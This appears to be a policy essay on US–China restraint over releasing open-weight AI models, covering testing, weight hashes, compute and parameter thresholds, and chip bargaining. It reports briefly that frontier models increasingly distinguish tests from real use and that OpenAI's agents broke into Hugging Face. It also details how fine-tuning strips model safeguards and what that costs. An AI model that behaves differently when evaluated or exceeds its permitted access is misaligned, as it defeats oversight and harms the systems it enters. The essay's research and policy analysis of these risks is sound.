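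Late evidence is still somewhat useful because the same few companies release new models every few months. If American testers found that a Chinese developer had understated what its last model could do, they could distrust its next report and press Beijing for earlier access. This works for dangers a country can survive once, such as a model that is somewhat better at attacking company networks, but it works poorly for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

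### A promise to test before release

Before a release, an outside government mostly sees what the developer chooses to tell it, which is usually very little. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved technical problems, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after someone had tampered with it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai reported no such test for Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. The companies may have run tests without reporting them, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, but another government can't check tests that go unreported.

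Moonshot gives outsiders a slightly better chance to test a model before its weights are published, because it sells access first. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after access went on sale and four days before the weights were published. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with more training, on 23 October and promised the weights twelve days later, on 4 November, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Twelve days is enough for a preliminary test, but no rule obliges Moonshot to wait that long, and another developer could publish its weights on launch day.

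Testers who use a model through a service also can't retrain it. The assessment of K3 compared it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were switched off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so the American companies' filters did not distort the comparison. K3's own safeguards barely interfered with the tests either. But the testers could not find out what K3 would do if a criminal group trained it specifically for attacks.

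Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary test results as a lower bound on what a modified model can do. They cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger, so tests may be most misleading for flagship models. They also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer could run the tests it promised, report the results honestly, and still miss most of the danger.

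One part of the promise is easy to check, that the developer releases the same version that was tested. A developer can compute a hash of its weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. If the testers publish the hash with their report before release, anyone who later downloads the model can compute it again and compare the two. Hugging Face could refuse to list a file whose hash didn't match. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a Chinese laboratory could send one to Washington without exporting the model. A changed hash would also show that the developer needed to test again. K3.1 Pro, for example, has different weights from K3, so the July assessment doesn't cover it.

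A matching hash doesn't show that the tests were any good. Other governments could check their quality after release by tampering with the public model and comparing the results with the original report. If the reports proved accurate across a series of Chinese and American releases, governments could reasonably rely on the promise to test. If outsiders kept finding abilities that the developers had missed, requiring a report before release would be of little use. In either case, if a report on a Chinese model was worrying, the American government's only option before release would be to ask Beijing to delay it.

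### Who could examine the weights first

Testers can measure the worst case before release only if they have access to the weights. For most open-weight models, sharing them early carries little risk for the developer, since it plans to publish the same file within weeks. If someone had stolen K3 on the day Moonshot announced it, Moonshot would have lost eleven days as the main seller. A theft would be much more serious if the tests showed that the model was too dangerous to publish. Early access is therefore riskiest for the models that most need testing, and testers would have to guard those weights as carefully as the developer does.

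Each government would object to some possible testers. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, so Beijing would be reluctant to give it an unreleased Chinese model. Washington would have similar doubts about a report from MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry. UK AISI publishes joint assessments with CAISI, so China would be unlikely to consider it neutral. A laboratory in Singapore might be acceptable to both sides, but it would need the staff and chips to retrain a model with trillions of parameters. Sending it the weights could also require a Chinese export licence if the draft catalogue takes effect.

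Testers could instead visit the developer and take away only their scores. The weights would stay in the company's building, but the testers would have to run their questions on the company's machines. Officials who test whether models help with biological weapons keep some of their questions secret, partly because the questions reveal what an attacker should look for. In a joint team, each side could use its own questions and tell the other only whether the model had crossed an agreed threshold. Both sides would still have to trust that the machines were running the model the company later published, though a hash of the weights would help confirm this.

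Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to share a model without giving it away, though none of them is ready for a model like K3:

- A developer can keep part of the model on its own servers and give the rest to testers. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and researchers don't know how hard this is for large models.
- A developer can tie a model to particular secure hardware. Few laboratories have such hardware, and it would be expensive to provide.
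- With homomorphic encryption, a computer can run a model without decrypting it. Current systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

For now, the most realistic arrangement is for each government to test its own country's models with full access, and for the other government to check those test reports after release. The government of the country that built a dangerous model would then decide whether to stop it.

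### How long built-in safeguards last

A promise to build in lasting safeguards would avoid much of this difficulty, because people could download a model freely and still be unable to use its most dangerous abilities. The two main ways to attempt this are to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and to train the finished model to resist tampering. Researchers measure the result in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly using a batch of examples.

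Ordinary safeguards do badly on this measure. Casper and colleagues report that testers have needed only dozens of steps to undo standard safety training and methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers who design stronger defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. A government should therefore give little weight to a durability claim that only the developer has tested.

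Filtering the training data is the safeguard that has lasted longest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the data, then trained models on it from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, on about 300 million fragments of text. Harmless further training didn't restore it either, which matters because most people who retrain a model have ordinary purposes. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

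Ten thousand steps is a large improvement, but a run that long is not expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a run on a filtered model with 6.9 billion parameters would cost about $50. The attacker would also need suitable training data and the knowledge to use it. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be, and the data may matter more than the price of computing.

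Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, also ran their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available data and others on data without viral proteins.

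The filter worked better as the models grew. Between the smallest and largest models, predictions of mutations in viral proteins improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore gained only 36% as much from size on viral proteins as the unfiltered ones did, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins. This is close to what a developer would want, a model that loses the dangerous ability and keeps the rest, but most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and predictions for some others hardly changed.

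Further training restored almost all of the performance that filtering had removed, even in the largest model, where it cost $47 to $79 in chip time. That model needed roughly 50 times as much computing to recover as a model with 150 million parameters, one-twentieth its size. If that trend continued up to K3's 104 billion active parameters, recovery would cost between $3,000 and $15,000. This is a very crude extrapolation from protein models to a language model 35 times the size of the largest one tested, but it suggests that size alone won't make filtering a serious barrier.

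Only one group has to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do this and publish the result, which people without any technical skill can then download. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of modified language models without safeguards are already available. A safeguard should therefore be judged by whether the most capable and determined attacker has the resources to remove it, not whether a typical criminal does.

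Chinese researchers are working on training against tampering. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a team mostly at Tsinghua University, introduces a method called Patcher. The developer first runs a long simulated attack on its own model and records how far the weights moved, a change written δ. It then adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

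α × E(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × E(θ),

where E measures how badly the model does at giving safe answers, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part rewards the model for staying safe after the attack, and the second for being safe as released. Long simulated attacks are expensive, so the developer uses each δ for many adjustments before calculating a new one.

The researchers attacked a small Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in several ways. In the case most favourable to Patcher, the model protected by it complied with 18% of harmful requests after the attack, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. In the least favourable case, the figures were 71% and 76%. The headline claim that Patcher cuts successful attacks by 53% to 68% comes from one of the three sets of harmful data used for the attacks. The improvement was much smaller with another set.

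Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether such defences survive an attacker who keeps going. They applied six earlier defences to four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and continued the attack in each of 72 runs. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release. In one setting, all six defended models ended almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks damaged the model's general abilities as well as its safeguards.

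They say the defences failed because the developer designs against a limited attack and then publishes the weights, after which the attacker decides how long to train. Patcher, which was not among the six defences, simulates longer attacks than earlier methods do. But those attacks are still limited in length, so Patcher may have the same weakness.

Another approach is to train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the weights, which the developer deletes before publishing the rest. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users. Researchers have tried this on language models with up to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models governments worry about.

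A foreign government could read the developer's account of its safeguards before a release but could not confirm it. Even after release, asking the model questions would not be enough to confirm the account, because a model with hidden knowledge can give the same answers as one without it. Testers would have to try to break the safeguards. If they succeeded, they could warn hospitals and browser makers but could not fix the copies already in circulation.

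No test can prove that a safeguard will survive every attack, so the promise would have to set a minimum cost, for example that restoring the dangerous ability takes at least $10 million. The strongest evidence for it would be several independent teams failing to restore the ability in a frontier-sized model, with more money and time than the developer had planned for. A single success below that cost would refute it. In published results on small models, the cost is well under $100, so no government could accept this promise today as a reason to allow a dangerous model's release.

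### A promise not to publish above a threshold

A breach of this promise would be obvious within hours, because the file would be on Hugging Face, but compliance is much harder to confirm. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and didn't, and Reuters' sources blamed American restrictions. Outsiders would have seen the same thing if Z.ai had finished the model and held it back because it was too dangerous. A company could also publish a model and claim it was stolen. A hash could show that the file was genuine, but not who had posted it.

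Beijing is in a better position to know. Since October, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this as a way for officials to gather data before deciding what to license. If Beijing agreed to share the register, it could give Washington advance notice of large models. It would not show whether companies' figures were true, so the notice's usefulness would depend on what the threshold measured.

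#### Computing

The draft Chinese catalogue uses training compute as one of its thresholds, as the abandoned American rule did, but nobody can read this figure from a weights file. Training compute, C, can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the amount of training text. The files that come with a model normally reveal N but not D, because training changes the values of the weights without adding any.

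Suppose Moonshot had trained two versions of K3, one on 15.5 trillion fragments and the other on 160 trillion. The first would have used about 10^25 FLOP and the second about 10^26, which is the threshold. Each file would take up 1.56 terabytes. The second model would probably perform better, but an inspector could not infer its training compute from its scores with much confidence, because a better training method or answers distilled from a stronger model could also have raised them.

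A rule would also have to define which computing counts. K3.1 Pro began as K3, so its total could include K3's original training or only the work done since. Developers also use computing for failed runs and for generating artificial training data. Without a definition, two honest companies could report quite different totals for the same work.

Better evidence would have to come from the data centre's chip records, electricity use and training logs. An American inspector would need Beijing's permission to see these in China, and a company could split the work among several sites. Researchers are also developing "proof of training", cryptographic records that would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing the data. These records could in principle also prove that a company had filtered out dangerous material. But Casper and colleagues say the method still needs far too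 much computing power for training runs with trillions of data points.

#### Parameters

Parameters are much easier to count. Anyone with the file can do it, and developers usually announce the number. Alibaba puts it in the name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, one of the four Chinese models that ChinaTalk lists above the draft catalogue's limit of 2 trillion. But ChinaTalk points out that developers choose the number of parameters, so a company could build a model just below the limit.

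K3, which uses 16 of its 896 sub-networks, or experts, at a time, shows how little this might cost. If the experts are all the same size, each has about

(2,800 − 104) ÷ (896 − 16) ≈ 3.06 billion parameters,

and the parts that are always active have about 104 − (16 × 3.06) ≈ 55 billion. Moonshot could get below 2 trillion by cutting the number of experts to 634. This alone would probably make the model somewhat weaker, but Moonshot could compensate by using more experts at a time.

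Engineers sometimes estimate the strength of a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time by multiplying its total parameters by its active parameters and taking the square root. The result is roughly the size of an ordinary model, which uses all its parameters, that would perform about as well. By this rule of thumb, a designer can make up for fewer active parameters by adding more total parameters.

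| | Kimi K3 | Redesigned model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 896 | 634 |
| Experts active at once | 16 | 30 |
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | Just under 2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 147 billion |
| Estimated equivalent size | 540 billion | 540 billion |
| Computing to train on 15.5 trillion fragments | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The redesigned model would be about as strong as K3 and would fall below both the parameter and computing limits. Moonshot would need about 40% more computing to train and run it, which is a burden for a company short of chips. The smaller file would also be easier for other people to run, including those the limits were meant to stop.

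A developer might not need to make that exchange. If Z.ai is right that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times its size, a limit of 2 trillion already misses some models as capable as those it covers. A company could also publish two 1.5-trillion-parameter models with a small program that sends each request to the better-suited one, and regulators would have to specify whether these counted as one model or two.

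#### Capability

Governments could instead set a threshold for what a model can do, such as how much it helps with making a pathogen. This would address the danger itself, and a developer could not avoid it by rearranging experts. But it would bring back all the problems of testing before release, since a company could miss an ability or choose not to look very hard. The results also depend on details of the test. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes as small as the random starting point of a training run overturned the conclusions about a safeguard. Two competent laboratories could therefore disagree about a model near the threshold.

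The two governments could find out how serious this problem is before signing anything. American and Chinese testers could each examine the same twenty existing open-weight models, with full access to the weights, and sort them into those above and below an agreed line. A third party could alter some of the models beforehand to make them appear weaker. If the two teams agreed on nearly all the models and caught the disguised ones, a capability threshold would be workable. To test a computing threshold, a developer could try to hide part of the computing used in a training run, and inspectors would then estimate the total FLOP from data-centre records.

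Even if a trial succeeded, American and Chinese testers would still need a way to see the other country's new models before release.

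## Does either government gain from holding back?

Even a promise that both governments could check would fail if either gained more by breaking it than by keeping it. Whether a government gains from holding back depends on whom the delay slows down and how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model.

### Whom a delay slows down

Withholding a model buys time only against people who have no other way to get something similar. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this observation into a mathematical model of one laboratory that has finished an AI model useful for both attack and defence. Commey divides the people affected into three groups:

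- sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one;
- opportunistic attackers, who act only when a capable model is easy to get;
- defenders, such as the many people who maintain software.

If the laboratory withholds the weights, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random wait, which averages 1/λ years. In Commey's example, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. After t years, a group's chance of still having no substitute is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights at once therefore raises the group's expected capability at that date by

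q × e^(−λt),

where q is the model's usefulness to the group.

If a model is held back, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year, and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the model therefore helps defenders more if it is equally useful to both groups. But opportunistic attackers would probably not have found a substitute, so they get almost the full benefit of the release.

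Commey gives each release policy a score,

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

Here b is the benefit of access, H is the expected harm, ρ discounts later years, and I is a one-off loss, included because nobody can recall published weights. H grows with the gap between adversaries' and defenders' capabilities, and it includes opportunistic misuse. Commey scored four policies with the example values, then found the best policy for each of 2,048 other combinations of values.

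| Policy | Score in the example | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders first, everyone later | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal safeguards | −1.96 | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Gated access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. The effects of individual inputs are more informative. Gated access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest. Faster adversaries reduce the share of combinations in which gated access is best from 25.3% to 12.9%.

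Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding a model doesn't weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a tool, so it can be justified only by the misuse it prevents. The United States and China are nearly in this position with each other, although the United States would lose a lead of several months if its strongest models' weights were published. The main benefit either government can gain from restraint is protection against criminals and terrorists.

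The model covers one laboratory that can commit itself to a policy, not two governments bargaining. It also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but when a foreign company publishes weights, both groups get the same substitute on the same day.

A delay also has to be long enough for defenders to use. Chosen defenders who get a model first gain a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's example, putting protection in place takes defenders 4.8 months on average. With the example's values, a one-year delay gives them a head start about 70% of the time, but an eleven-day delay, which is how long Moonshot held back Kimi K3's weights, does so only about 7% of the time.

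### An illustrative case

Suppose an American developer finishes a powerful model and decides not to publish its weights for 12 months. After 4 months, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The American developer's decision has kept such a model out of public hands for 4 months instead of 12. This example is invented, except that the 4-month gap is in line with the shorter measured lags between closed and open models.

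Suppose also that each country gains 3 points for every month of delay, because criminals do less damage, and that a country loses 2 points for every month it holds back a finished model, because it loses users and influence. The scores below are relative to immediate publication by the American developer.

| Case | Delay gained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American developer holds back alone for 12 months | 4 months | −12 | +12 |
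| Both hold back until month 12 | 12 months | +12 | +20 |
| Both hold back, but a French developer publishes in month 7 | 7 months | −3 | +5 |
| The same, but both may publish as soon as anyone else does | 7 months | +7 | +15 |

China does better because its developer finishes 4 months later and so holds back for less time. The United States loses more than it gains if it holds back alone, but both countries benefit if they both hold back. The French release removes most of that benefit, and the United States would have done better to publish at the start. The agreement becomes worthwhile again if it lets both countries publish once somebody else has done so. Following the same rule without an agreement would make holding back slightly worthwhile for the United States, because it would stop waiting in month 4 and score 12 − 8 = 4.

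These scores leave out the advantage of publishing first. If China broke the agreement in month 4, it would score 12 points plus whatever it gained by having the only such model on offer. It scores 20 by complying, so it would do better to break the agreement if that advantage were worth more than 8 points. Nobody knows how large the advantage is, but Chinese companies became known abroad largely by publishing strong models before anyone else did.

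Uncertainty about dates shortens the delay further. If the Chinese and French developers work independently and need an average of 4 and 7 months respectively, with random waits like Commey's, the first of them will publish after about two and a half months on average.

The 3 points a month could also be a loss rather than a gain. A delay keeps the model from hospitals and software maintainers as well as from criminals. If it hurts the hospitals and maintainers more than the criminals, both countries would be worse off even if they kept the agreement perfectly.

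### What each side would give up

China would lose customers abroad if it held back. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the advisory firm Trivium China, said in July that companies everywhere want cheap AI they can control, and that Chinese companies are almost the only ones supplying it. She thinks this demand will last longest in developing countries, and that China would give up the most momentum it has ever had in technology if it permanently banned exports of open models.

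If Chinese companies stopped releasing open weights, they would also lose their best way to cope with the chip shortage, which is to let foreign hosts serve their users. Each new American chip rule therefore gives a company like Moonshot more to lose by stopping.

A joint limit would contradict the US government's declared support for open models. American companies would also lose cheap suppliers. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal software firm Harvey among those reported to use Chinese models. But the strongest American models are already closed, so their developers would give up much less than Moonshot or DeepSeek would.

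The companies' preferences are a poor guide to what is safe. Commey points out that a developer of closed models keeps its subscription revenue whether or not withholding the weights protects anyone. A developer of open models gains users and may set a technical standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse. Either could sincerely believe that its business model is also the safer one.

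### The harm they share

Both governments say they fear misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave preventing it as a purpose of the planned talks in May, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry also gave it as a reason for its draft export controls in October, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

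China has reason to worry about attacks that use its models, even when the victims are abroad. Schaefer expects that an attack on another country would make China look irresponsible after all its talk of safety. An attacker could also use a Chinese model against power stations or banks in China.

How much misuse a government would prevent by holding back a model depends on who could run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3, as Commey notes, so most opportunistic attackers would have to rent access from a host. Holding back a smaller model with the same abilities would prevent more misuse.

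Werbach (2025) argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding software flaws that nobody else knows about, also have military or intelligence value, so neither government is likely to give them up. This is a serious obstacle to limiting development, but much less of an obstacle to limiting publication, because a spy agency that wants to use a model for these purposes has good reason to keep its weights private.

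Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC on 20 November that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, mostly Chinese, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The claim about attacks is wrong, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But if Bessent, who leads the talks, thinks a technological lead is the best protection, he has less reason to make concessions in return for Chinese restraint.

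### Chips as the price of restraint

Beijing may want something in return, and it wants few things more than access to chips. In an editorial on 12 November, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state newspaper China Daily accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later the US Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centres.

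China's foreign ministry replied that the rule went against the consensus between the two governments, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The report describes an existing tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing to the United States. Chip policy was therefore already part of a trade unrelated to AI safety. If Washington promised to hold off again in return for limits on open weights, Beijing could say it was already supplying minerals in exchange for that restraint.

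A large amount of computing is at stake. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027.

Washington might offer to sell China older chips instead. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says Chinese buyers have placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can get under licence, because China is building its own supply. Trump has suggested allowing sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Such an offer probably wouldn't persuade Beijing to hold back a flagship model now.

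Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That will be difficult because the AI and trade talks overlap. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue, and in November they also discussed American complaints about rare-earth shipments.

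The dispute has not stopped the governments from talking. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI and didn't mention chips. But Beijing gives up very little by talking and would give up a good deal by holding back a flagship model, so the meeting doesn't show that China would accept restraint without getting something in return.

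### Suspicion and secrecy

Chinese experts are also wary of American calls for caution. On 30 November Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, published essays arguing for a more careful pace. At a forum in Hong Kong that week, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, replied that development matters most. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with interests at stake.

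The same experts still favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong would accept safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. His objection is to a general slowdown, so he might accept a rule that delayed one demonstrably dangerous model. But Gao and Gong are advisers, and neither decides what Chinese companies may publish.

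Statements by American officials make the suspicion more reasonable. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead", and according to Frudd, Trump said that whoever wins in AI wins. MacCarthy warns that Washington might use a ban on Chinese models to protect American AI companies, as it uses tariffs to protect American carmakers. But a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons can still be useful even if some of its supporters also want to hurt a competitor.

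Secrecy makes it harder to judge whether waiting is worthwhile. In the illustrative case, the American developer needs to know that its Chinese rival is 4 months behind, but the rival has no reason to reveal this. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September doesn't solve this problem. The governments have not said what information each side would share through it, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) observed soon afterwards.

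The two sides also start with different information. American testers can download China's best open models, but Chinese testers can't download the closed American ones, so Beijing would have to decide how much to give up without seeing what it was competing against. Both governments may also want to hide what their tests find. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, an intelligence agency could exploit it until the other side learned about it.

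### Divided governments and short promises

The American government is divided over how hard to press China. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, said in November that he was frustrated with the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips, according to Head Topics. Trump had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that he didn't think you should insult China just before visiting it.

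Congress may limit what Trump can promise China on chips. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expects Democrats, who are about to take control of both chambers, to take a firmer line after a scandal over Nvidia chips that may have reached China. It also expects lawmakers to add more export controls to the annual defence bill. Beijing could hardly rely on a promise that Congress might override within weeks.

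There is less evidence of divisions in Beijing. Schaefer says the leadership is trying to balance competitive models, security and control over technology that leaves the country. The commerce ministry has to pursue all three through one catalogue while also promoting trade. These conflicting goals don't prove that rival factions exist, but they could cause the same hesitation when a company asks to publish a dangerous and very popular model.

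Beijing has responded to the divisions in Washington by relying on Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Trump is "Xi's best option". Trump said much the same in Shenzhen when he told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, but Trump's term ends in about two years.

The trade truce is even shorter, lasting only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A 12-month promise on model weights made at the Miami summit in December would outlast it by eleven months. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts also see the unfinished tariff deal as a threat to the détente.

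Trump's position also changes. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen, but after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. These statements can be reconciled if he means rules that each country sets for itself, but none of them would reassure a Chinese company about to give up a year of sales.

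A shorter promise would be easier to believe. The two governments could agree to hold back one model for three months while software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. The agreement would end before most political conditions changed, and each side would risk less if the other cheated.

### Could restraint come without an agreement?

Both governments already control some of their best models for their own reasons. MacCarthy, who also co-wrote the Brookings essay on technical talks, argued in July that Washington had in effect created a licensing regime, in which officials decide who may use the strongest American models. He said China was moving towards a similar system that would require its most capable models to be closed. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, likewise saw the coming dialogue as a sign that the rivalry was changing, with both governments tightening their control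 over frontier AI.

If each government restrains its developers to protect itself, neither has to trust the other or pay for the result. The illustrative case gives this some support, since the United States did slightly better by waiting until somebody else published than by publishing at once. In July, Schaefer guessed that Beijing would choose a compromise of this kind, letting companies offer a new model online immediately but requiring a security assessment or licence before they published its weights.

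She was right that the commerce ministry might use its catalogue of controlled technologies, and it proposed doing so in October. But the draft would grant automatic licences for open-source releases, so it may not delay them much. MacCarthy's prediction has been less accurate so far. Moonshot published K3's weights thirteen days after his essay appeared, and the draft doesn't require the strongest models to be closed.

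The two systems are also less similar than they look, because Washington's June order restricted the use of closed models, while China's draft would restrict the transfer of weights. Neither government currently stops a company from publishing a strong model's weights, even when tests show the model is dangerous. So far, both have mostly tightened control over what their companies were already keeping private.

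Commerce reversed part of the June order within three weeks, which also shows how quickly a government can abandon restraint when its own companies bear the cost.

The best evidence that a government will hold back without an agreement would be a decision to do so at some disadvantage to itself. For example, China's commerce ministry might delay a popular model's release for two months so that testers could examine it with its refusals removed, even though a foreign rival was about to release its own. In the United States, MacCarthy proposes that Congress or regulators require platforms such as Hugging Face to host only those foreign open models that have passed safety tests. If both governments adopted rules like these and used similar tests, an agreement would need to cover less.

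Same-day licences for every open release would count against the idea, as would a rush to publish models with more than 2 trillion parameters before the Chinese catalogue takes effect, if the ministry did nothing to slow it. The clearest evidence against it would be a government that found a serious danger in a model, delayed it, and then allowed its release because a competitor had published first. A self-interested government would do this under the exit clause in the illustrative case.

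Restraint of this kind would therefore tend to be short, ending when the least patient developer released its model. It could still give defenders time to fix known flaws if both governments measured the delay from the same point and tested for the same dangers. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could compare those requirements without either side promising to hold a model back.

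## Would an agreement between Washington and Beijing be enough?

An agreement between the United States and China would bind only developers in those two countries. A company in Paris or Seoul could still publish a model as strong as the ones Moonshot and OpenAI had agreed to hold back, and anyone could download it. How soon that might happen depends on how close developers elsewhere are to the Chinese ones.

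### Who else publishes strong models

Mistral, a French company, is the best-known developer of open weights outside the United States and China. In December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at once. DeepSeek had published a model of almost the same size a year earlier. By the square-root rule of thumb, Mistral Large 3 is equivalent to an ordinary model of about 166 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 to one of 540 billion.

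Several governments also support open models. SK Telecom published a model with 519 billion parameters in early 2026 as part of a South Korean programme to build national models, and Swiss public universities published a much smaller one in 2025.

Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. In 2026, CAISI, Epoch AI and UK AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. The leading open models they named were Chinese, so developers elsewhere probably trail the American frontier by more than that, but it is unclear how much more.

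Mistral probably has enough chips to catch up. It trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200s, which have about the same computing speed as H100s. At 40% of their top speed, they would perform

3,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second,

so a run of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what K3 may have needed, would take a little over three months. Mistral would need more computing for experiments and for serving customers. But its lag probably has more to do with data, methods and staff, all of which it could improve if it had more money.

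### What countries that build on Chinese models would lose

Singapore's national AI programme makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It has built versions on Meta's Llama, on Google's Gemma and, in late 2025, on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. In the United Arab Emirates, a state-backed university and the company G42 used another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the base for K2 Think, released in September 2025. K2 Think is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Its second version, released in early 2026, uses a base model that the university trained itself.

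An agreement that covered only the largest models would have little effect on these projects. A model with 32 billion parameters is about one-sixtieth of the 2-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft catalogue. Alibaba could also keep a dangerous flagship model private, use it to train smaller models, and publish those.

A complete halt to Chinese releases would affect far more people. Cheung and Wang note that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. People would keep the models they already had, but Sharma argues that countries depend on future releases. K3 would still translate Malay as well as it does today, but a hospital that used it to look for security flaws would gradually fall behind attackers with newer tools.

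For some of these users, closed American models would be a poor substitute. According to Sharma, people in Malaysia describe Chinese open models as "something you can control", while most of what the United States offers such countries would keep them in the dependence they are trying to escape. They could use American open models instead, but she says American laboratories treat those as a side project.

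Switching models is still fairly easy. Sharma says a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter isn't locked in to a Chinese one, and that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. She worries that switching will get harder as software, adapted models and trained engineers accumulate around the Chinese model families. If she is right, a halt in 2028 would hurt adopters more than one in 2026, and they would resist it more strongly.

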